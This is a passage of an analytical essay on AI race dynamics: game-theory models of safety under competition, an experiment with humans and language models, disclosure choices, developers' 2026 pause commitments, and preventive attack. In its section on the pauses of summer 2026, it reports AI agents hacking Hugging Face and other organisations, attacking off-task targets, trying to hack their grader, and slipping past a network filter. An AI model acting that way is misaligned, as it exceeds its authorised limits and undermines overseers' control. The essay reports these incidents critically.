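- **Public information.** Everyone knows every team's capability, and the leader chooses Δ/e, up to 1.

If two teams have an enmity of 1, capabilities between 0 and 2, and no information, both choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If a team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.005, but the risk of disaster would also rise by 0.01 in the half of races it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

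With private information, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%. With public information, the leader's capability exceeds its rival's by less than 1 in three-quarters of races, and in those races the leader takes less than full safety precautions. The overall risk of disaster is 42%.

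The table extends this example to three and five teams, which correspond to today's leading company with two or four strong rivals.

| Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this example, the number of rivals matters much more than whether they can see each other's positions. Moving from public to private information lowers the risk by about eight percentage points with two teams and by less than one point with five. Reducing the number of teams from five to two lowers it by at least 25 points.

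However, extra teams can lower the risk under private information if capability matters far more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors mean more danger. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most tasks.) In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's resources stay fixed, splitting them among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, the model's companies race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI.

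Secrecy of position can make a leader more careful when its lead is small and less careful when its lead is large, but the averages in the table obscure this difference. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5, again with two teams and an enmity of 1. If neither team knows the other's capability, the leader chooses a safety of 0.75, whatever its rival's capability. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety of only 0.1 when its rival's capability is 1.4, but complete safety when its rival's is 0.4.

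In this comparison, both teams know equally little. The model doesn't include a leader that hides its own position while watching its rival's, which is probably what most leaders would prefer.

Private information can be more dangerous than public information. With two teams, enmity of 0.5, and capability ranging only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 78% under private information and 67% under public.

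The case with no information is the hardest to apply to today's developers. Armstrong and colleagues defended it by saying that AI researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their models on dozens of benchmarks and can see how their rivals' released models perform, so they fall somewhere between the cases of private and public information.

### When a small lead does not decide the race

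Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objected to the 2013 model's assumptions that the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead, and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. They later published a journal version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

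They let luck affect the result. If two teams have scores *k₁* and *k₂*, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 rather than enmity. The number *m* is *decisiveness*, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At zero, the race is a coin toss. At 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

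Cutting corners gains a team less when luck matters more. In the 2013 model, two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions. With luck included and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 2/*m*, capped at 1. That means a third of full precautions if *m* is 6, and full precautions if *m* is 2 or less.

This can reverse the earlier result about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, in which public information is safer than private when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. As luck matters more, teams that can see they are close soon stop cutting corners, because the extra risk no longer gains them much. Under private information, a weak team never learns that it is far behind, so it keeps taking risks.

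At the other extreme, the risk is also nearly the same with public and private information. For the same enmity and range of capabilities, the formulas in the 2013 paper give 49% for both.

A wider margin therefore has different effects in different races. The table shows the results of the equations that include luck for two teams that have an enmity of 1 and know each other's capability.

| Decisiveness | Risk with no margin | Risk with a margin of 0.5 | Risk with a margin of 1 |
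|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 6 | 67% | 52% | 19% |
| Infinite (the 2013 model) | 100% | 50% | 0% |

A wider margin makes a disaster less likely in the two more decisive races, but slightly more likely when decisiveness is 2. The leader takes full precautions with or without a margin, but a team 0.5 behind cuts its safety to 0.78 and still wins 36% of the time.

### How decisive the race to advanced AI is

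Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery and colleagues suggest that it will be high if progress comes mainly from applying more computing power to known methods, since the best-equipped developer should then win. It will be lower if developers have to search among many uncertain approaches.

The evidence is mixed. Compute explained most of the rise in the best scores up to March 2025, but reasoning models were a new method that changed the ranking of developers. If a lead depends on secret methods, the race is probably also less decisive, because another developer could find the next important method.

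Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It later ran the first test even though some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

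Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more dangerous as it became more decisive. But the United States had also entered the war, which gave it another reason to hurry.

They also sort four historical cases by the size of the gap and by how much the competitors knew. They consider risk high in the space race, where the gap was small and public, and in the race for long-range missiles, where it was large and hidden. They consider risk low in South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme, where the gap was small and hidden, and among countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where it was large and public. One hand-picked case of each kind can illustrate the theory but can't test it.

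The missile race is the most useful of the four for judging secure leads, because the United States was ahead and did not know it. The United States took Khrushchev's boasts seriously, built missiles as if it were behind, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. So a country with a lead may not be more careful if it doesn't know it is ahead.

### Disasters caused by the losers

In the 2013 model, a careful winner is enough to prevent a disaster, because the losers' systems are harmless. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead calculate overall safety as γ times the winner's safety plus 1 − γ times the loser's. When γ is 1, only the winner's safety matters, and when it is 0.5, both developers' safety matters equally.

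Lowering γ tends to make teams less careful, because the winner's own precautions then do less to prevent a disaster. In the earlier example with two teams and no information, the risk rises from zero to 50% if the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, because both teams then choose a safety of 0.5. Carbon emissions pose the same problem, since each country bears the full cost of cutting its own but gets only part of the benefit. Weak teams can become more careful if enmity is below 1, because their precautions now matter even if they lose, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the overall risk still rises.

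Emery and colleagues expect γ to be close to 1 if a sudden discovery gives one developer a much more powerful system and the others can copy a safe version of it. If progress is gradual, the other developers will have powerful systems too, and γ will be lower. Several developers are now within a few months of one another, which looks more like the gradual case. If so, even a very careful leader would reduce only part of the risk.

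### Why a wider gap can be more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race in which the competitors can wait. Two states learn about a technology in three steps, and luck affects how fast they learn. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third step, the technology becomes completely safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which measures the enmity between the states.

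In one example, a state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys its most powerful version, and a 1% chance if it deploys the version one step below. A laggard at the first step has only one version to deploy, so it must accept the 11% risk or wait. If it catches up with the leader at the second step, it can get the same performance at a 1% risk.

The effect of the gap then depends on what the laggard does. If enmity is low enough, both states wait for the safe version. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is unlikely to win, the laggard waits until it catches up, and a tie is more dangerous than a gap. But if enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning, it deploys its risky version immediately, so a gap is more dangerous.

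The leader may take more risk to win quickly and end the race before the laggard can cause a disaster. A lead can therefore make the leader less careful, even if nobody is likely to overtake it in knowledge.

According to Stafford and colleagues, risk is often lowest when the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning even if it cuts corners. A leader that starts to pull away might therefore make the race more dangerous before making it safer.

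A leak can make a laggard more or less careful, depending on how far behind it is. If a hostile laggard that is already cutting corners on safety obtains the leader's methods, it may catch up and become more careful. But a laggard that had no hope of winning may get just close enough to start taking safety risks to win.

The 2013 model gives a different result because a laggard cannot win once everyone knows each other's capability, so its recklessness never matters. In the model that includes luck, a laggard can win, so a wider margin raised the risk when decisiveness was 2.

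The same study found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is behind. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, neither state deploys anything yet. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage. A safety improvement that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely, though a much larger improvement would make it less likely.

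Stafford and colleagues marked their paper as preliminary, and when there are several possible outcomes, they focus on the safest. In their model, the leader's position also has no effect on the laggard's chance of ending the race. If a big enough lead made it impossible for the laggard to win, or persuaded it to quit, a wide gap would look safer than it does in the model.

### An experiment with 338 people

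Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told them to imagine they were companies developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned the player more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or each got 50 if they were level.

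A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Two players who chose Unsafe throughout a nine-round race would each earn 68 points before any setback. With a maximum risk of 90%, each could expect to keep about seven. Two players who always chose Safe would each keep 59.

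Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. People in the 90% group did not choose Unsafe less often than those in the 60% group. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict their choices either.

The finding about leaders comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step ahead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (p = 0.048), controlling for the player's first choice in the race. Without that control, the reduction was about 21% and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). This is weak evidence because the analysis was unplanned and the result's statistical significance depends on one control variable.

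Being ahead didn't seem to make every leader more careful. The same estimates imply that each step ahead raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 19% when that player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe. So leaders who were already careful tended to stay careful, while those who had got ahead by taking risks may have kept taking them.

The opponent's last choice was a much better predictor. A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing it too. If developers behave similarly, a leader's precautions may depend more on whether its rivals visibly take risks than on how far ahead it is. But the researchers warn that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

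The rules also encouraged players who were behind to take risks. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer the setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe for the higher payment without expecting to suffer it. In a race towards dangerous AI, a disaster could harm the losers as well, so they would have more reason to be careful.

### Language models as players

In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

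The researchers also ran races with three to five players and compared leaders with players in last place. The table shows how often two small OpenAI models chose Unsafe. In some races, the instructions described the company's executive as comfortable with large risks.

| Model and instructions | When leading | When last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63% | 50% |
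| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 87% |

Without a description, GPT-5-nano took fewer risks when it was ahead, much as people seemed to. With the description of a risk-seeking executive, it took more risks when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so the players most inclined to choose Unsafe tend to become leaders. The same problem could affect comparisons of real developers. If the leading developer looked careless, that might be how it got ahead rather than a result of being ahead.

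A model may also choose sensible-looking moves without keeping track of the game. In a separate test, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The researchers did not report this test for the models in the table, so they may have tracked the race better.

Pham and colleagues also reran the analysis of the human players and got almost identical estimates, including for the effect of being ahead. Since they used the same data, their results confirm the original calculations but don't show that other people would behave the same way.

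### Applying the games to AI developers

In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers against changing their views too much because of any one model, including their own. They also point out that leading AI developers regularly published capability results while investing significantly in safety research, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts for close rivals. Developers now publish less about their methods, but rivals can still judge their progress fairly well from the models they release.

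All three models assume that precautions slow development or reduce performance. Some clearly do, such as holding back a finished AI system for testing. Others may not, since a separate team can study safety while the rest of the company works on the next system, and customers may prefer a more reliable product. Where safety helps sales, a developer has reason to invest in it even with a rival close behind.

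The games also end when somebody wins, but AI developers sell one model after another. A careless company could lose customers or attract regulators long before any final victory, so even a narrow leader has a reason to be careful. However, real leaders know less about their position than the experiment's players, who saw the exact score after every round. A developer that can't see its rivals' internal models may think it has to hurry when it doesn't.

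Enmity may also differ from one rival to another, whereas the 2013 model gives every team the same level. Suppose full precautions take six months, and the leader is two months ahead of another American company with an enmity of 0.3. Under the formula, the leader could take full precautions. But if it is also four months ahead of a Chinese developer with an enmity of 0.9, its safety falls to about 0.74. The Chinese developer then limits the leader's precautions, even though it is further behind, so the leader would not become more careful by widening its lead over the American company.

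## Deciding what to disclose, and how leading developers have used their leads

A leading developer decides how much of its lead to give away. It can publish its methods, announce its results or let outsiders inspect its work, and each choice affects how long it could pause development to work on safety before rivals caught up.

### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared more. He considered openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and how each kind would affect two problems: getting advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

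His main worry about sharing science and code is that it narrows the gap between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate the leader from the rest, so more developers stay close behind. Suppose a reliable way of controlling an AI system takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. In a tight race, a less careful team would overtake one that did this work. With enough competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without safeguards.

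A close race also rules out safeguards that make a system less effective. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer with a large advantage in technology or compute could accept that handicap, even briefly while it looked for a better safeguard.

The gap model gives a rough idea of how much secrecy a six-month pause would require. Suppose again that the leader's methods improve threefold a year and the rival's twofold, and that the lead has reached its lasting size. If the leader stops all research while the rival keeps discovering and copying, the rival catches up after about 0.46/*L* years, which is just under three months at a leak rate of 2, five and a half months at 1, and 22 months at 0.25. At a leak rate of 1, the leader would end a six-month pause slightly behind. A leader that published everything could not pause without losing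 its lead in methods, though it might still be ahead in compute.

Bostrom also gives arguments for openness. Sharing lets more people use existing techniques at little extra cost. It could speed up progress too. If advanced AI could save many lives, that would matter a great deal to people alive today, almost 1% of whom die each year. But he expects a little more openness to speed up progress only modestly.

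Openness also makes it harder for one developer to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this reason for co-founding OpenAI, arguing that if everyone has AI, no small group can dominate the rest. Bostrom objects that some dangers, such as an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and expensive to defend against, may be harder to control when more groups have the technology. He adds that if many developers build on the same shared code, their systems may all have the same flaw.

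Secrecy also weakens outside checks. A developer gets much less feedback about whether its AI is safe than about how well it performs, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Outsiders may catch mistakes that insiders miss. They may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on improving one company's product.

Bostrom therefore judges each kind of openness separately. He calls sharing safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else, and generally welcomes openness about goals, plans and governance. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. It also shows governments when and where to step in if they want to take over a project.

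For science and code, his answer depends on timing. Methods published long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread by then anyway, so a developer could share them early and stop later. But if it can stop whenever it likes, its openness is not a convincing promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

### What a leader loses and gains by disclosing

Bostrom asked what would be good for the world. A developer deciding what to disclose also has to consider its own position, and the table applies his distinctions to that decision.

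| What the leader discloses | Likely cost to its lead | What it may get in return |
|---|---|---|
| Recent methods and source code | High, unless rivals are about to find the same methods | Easier recruitment, improvements by outsiders |
| Training data | High if rivals can't buy or generate something similar | Outside checks on what the model learned from |
| Safety techniques | Low, unless they also improve the product or reveal its design | Criticism from experts, safer rival systems |
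| Capabilities | No technique lost, but rivals may work harder | Time for governments and the public to prepare |
| Goals, plans and governance | Very low | Trust, and possibly less enmity |
| Methods, shown privately to evaluators | Depends on how many people see them | Outside checks without publication |

Publishing code saves rivals more work than publishing a paper. Meta, for example, had only OpenAI's paper to work from and took two years to release an equivalent of GPT-3.

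Safety techniques can be hard to separate from other methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made language models much more useful. A leader that shares such a technique improves its rivals' products as well as their safety.

Private access for evaluators is a compromise between secrecy and publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive.

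Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and access to internal tools. They can't see customer data or the company's privileged exchanges with its lawyers. Anthropic also withholds the architecture of its models by default, because the evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. It may share architectural details when a risk assessment requires them. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in a few categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers them excessive.

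The earlier estimate of how long a method stays secret shows why a company might make an exception for architecture. If each person who knows a method has a 4% chance per year of taking it to a rival, as assumed there, telling six evaluators shortens the average wait before a rival gets it from six months to a little over five when 50 employees know it, and from 30 months to about 19 when only ten do. The evaluators have signed binding agreements, so the real risk is probably lower, but it is still greatest for the most closely held secrets.

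Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside evaluators want this access. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. A dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before then, and much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors its own systems. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies granted this access.

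In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that the developers have not delivered the full access they promised. He writes that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, which makes inspection expensive and awkward. This criticism fits Anthropic's case, where the company removed the evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic's research speed-up. METR could still publish its conclusion, but readers could not check most of the reasons for it.

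A leader that relies on its own reports has an even bigger problem, because it chooses what they disclose. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes an admission by Anthropic's chief executive about the company's long risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### Promises to pause that depend on a lead

Anthropic has written the link between leads and caution into its own rules. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with a conditional one.

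Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. The delay would last until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. A model would count as highly capable if, for example, it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. But the commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

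Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are worse. It makes no such promise when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. The company reasons that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

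This argument is similar to Bostrom's, but the rule depends on knowing how advanced rivals are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A rival that hides its best model could therefore keep Anthropic from getting clear evidence that it is ahead. Anthropic might then have no duty to pause even if it was far ahead.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. An Anthropic insider who pushed for the change explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The insider accepts that Anthropic still gave many people the impression that the promise was binding.

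Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that, without regulation, no company could slow down alone.

Other developers have made their safeguards depend on rivals' behaviour too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warned in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike Anthropic, neither company made its duty to pause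 depend on being ahead.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the software grading it.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training. In August it announced that it had stopped for two weeks all reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August and paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its new controls. On 3 September it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

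Later that month, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It then shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Despite these interruptions, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was second on the Artificial Analysis index by 17 November.

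Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, but it kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

The incidents explain these pauses better than any lead does. When OpenAI stopped training in August, its best released model was slightly behind Anthropic's, although OpenAI already had Astra internally. A company whose agents have just attacked another business also has reasons to stop that are unrelated to competition, such as legal liability and the risk that the same agents will do it again. After Astra's release, OpenAI led Anthropic by about seven weeks, enough to cover a two-week pause but not a long one.

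A better example of a leader giving up part of its lead came earlier in the year. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Claude Mythos back from February to June, probably giving up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic used its lead much as Bostrom hoped a leader would.

But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at cyberattacks by the end of April, and Anthropic withheld Mythos for more than a month after that while still using it for its own research. A developer that withholds a finished model loses sales and public standing, but this slows its next model much less than pausing training would. Amodei made the claim in October, months after the event, and outsiders can't check how large the lead was.

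### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In June, before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic called for a coordinated pause that each company could verify. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* points out that there was no way to confirm that rivals had stopped, no agreed definition of progress that is too fast, and nobody with the authority to call a pause. OpenAI preferred to leave the decision to democratic governments, saying that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

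On 12 September, Amodei proposed slowing the rate at which AI models improve. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable swarm of agents could do far more damage than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time well. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

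Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers would first let in embedded evaluators, then companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Hosting evaluators costs money and reduces secrecy, but it doesn't require a company to slow its research. According to Amodei, a coordinated slowdown would give developers more time without taking away their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

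Security plays the same role in this plan as in Bostrom's argument, but for a country instead of a company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei does not want China to overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown. He therefore supports limits on chip exports, better protection against theft of models and measures against unauthorised distillation. If these measures preserved the American lead, American companies would have more time to spend on safety.

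OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to let in evaluators. Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the proposal. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

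Both governments rejected the idea. Alberto reports that President Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Later in September, leading American developers signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The US government had accepted something close to Amodei's first step without agreeing to limit the pace of AI.

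The replies suggest that leading companies were willing to slow down together, but they are weak evidence of what any of them would give up. A company that agrees to a joint slowdown gives up nothing until the others agree too, and the American government had already refused.

### What Anthropic has done alone since October

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further and described steps Anthropic had taken alone. It had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

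Amodei said no incident forced this delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one. It promised to extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

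Anthropic took these steps without a secure lead. Its best released model was roughly level with OpenAI's, and Google was close behind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. In it, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the top American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than a year.

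So a developer can apparently slow down for weeks without being clearly ahead, contrary to the simplest version of the argument that only a developer with a secure lead can do so. One explanation is that better security also protects the lead. Anthropic may lose six weeks of training, but it spent some of that time making the new model's weights harder to steal.

Anthropic also introduced a rule that when it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

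The length of the wait matters because new models come out quickly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and its next leading model, Fable 5.2, seven weeks apart. If it finished a better model every seven weeks, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of this research for two of its seven weeks as the company's best. A wait of 60 to 90 days is longer than seven weeks, so researchers would always be using an older model. Because that model could still help them, the longer wait would weaken the feedback from AI to research but not end it.

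Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic first disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its stock market listing documents, filed on 26 October. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the author believes Anthropic did postpone something. But the company listed its shares eleven days before Amodei's essay, and a reputation for safety may help it with investors and customers. It released models that mattered for current sales, such as Fable 5.2, before the listing.

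Amodei argues that when Anthropic adopts a good safety practice, competitors copy it to attract staff and customers, and that this works better if Anthropic is in front. He admits that being in front also pushes competitors to speed up. Zvi doubts that the added influence is worth a faster race, because he considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low and thinks the company could encourage good practices from second place.

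None of these cases comes close to the pause Bostrom had in mind. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic has postponed its next training run by at least six weeks. The longest delay came when Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public for about four months, but its own researchers could use the model during that time.

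## Judging whether a secret lead provokes attacks by or on other projects

A leader can use its extra time to make AI safer or to make sure nobody catches up, and its rivals may act before they know which it is doing. A government that thinks it is losing a race it must not lose might try to wreck the leading project before it succeeds. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of advanced AI for themselves or to deny them to a rival.

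### Who has a reason to strike first

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why two states might fight even when a deal would leave both better off. One reason is that the balance of power is about to shift and the state that will be stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 in total, or about 5 a year. The laggard has a 50% chance of winning a war today but only a 10% chance after the leader makes a breakthrough next year. War would cost each side 10, so fighting today is worth 40 to the laggard. The leader could offer it a permanent share worth 45, which both would prefer to war. But after the breakthrough, a war would be worth nothing to the laggard, so the leader could take everything back. The leader can guarantee at most one year's benefit, or 5, so the laggard attacks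 now.

The side that expects to be weaker later has the reason to attack. If the leader expects its lead to last, it can wait and bargain. If it expects to lose the lead, it has a reason to attack while it is ahead. In the gap model, a leak rate of 1 cut a 12-month lead to about seven months over one year. If AI-assisted research makes the lead grow instead, the laggard has the reason to attack. If both sides expect the gap to stay the same, neither does.

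A patient leader may still be dangerous, because a growing lead could let it suppress its rivals more easily later. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use a healthy lead to make superintelligence safe and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this plan requires China not to start a preventive war while it falls behind. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting the regime, or disarm it with acceptable losses.

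Whether the laggard does better by fighting depends heavily on how much war would harm it. If the harm were 60 instead of 10, as it easily might be in a nuclear exchange, fighting today would be worth −10, and the laggard would do better to accept whatever the leader left it.

### How secrecy leads to mistaken attacks

In Fearon's example, both sides know when the shift will come. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), examined what happens when a rival can't clearly see whether a state is arming. If the rival could see the state arming, and would lose less by attacking than by letting it arm, the state would have no reason to start. When arming is hard to see, the state may risk it, and the rival may attack a state that isn't arming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no nuclear weapons programme.

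The real numbers for AI are unknown, but suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leader succeeded and 20 if it attacked, and an attack would certainly stop the leader. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance that the leader is close to success is above 20%. When that chance is just above 20%, almost four in five attacks would hit a project that was not close.

Secrecy can push a rival past that point. Suppose the rival starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that the leader is close. A leader that is close always bars outsiders from its laboratories, and one that isn't does so 30% of the time, to protect commercial secrets. When the rival sees outsiders barred, it should raise its estimate to 27%, which is enough to justify an attack. A developer that suddenly becomes secretive is more alarming than one that always was. If every developer had always barred outsiders, the rival's estimate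 would stay at 10%.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model how a state's estimate of when another state will complete a nuclear bomb affects its decision to attack. The state gets imperfect intelligence about the other's programme, holds off while it thinks the bomb is far away, and attacks when it thinks the bomb is near. A leading AI developer that hides its progress might therefore gain time if rivals underestimate that progress, or be attacked years too early if they overestimate it.

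### Deterrence by sabotage

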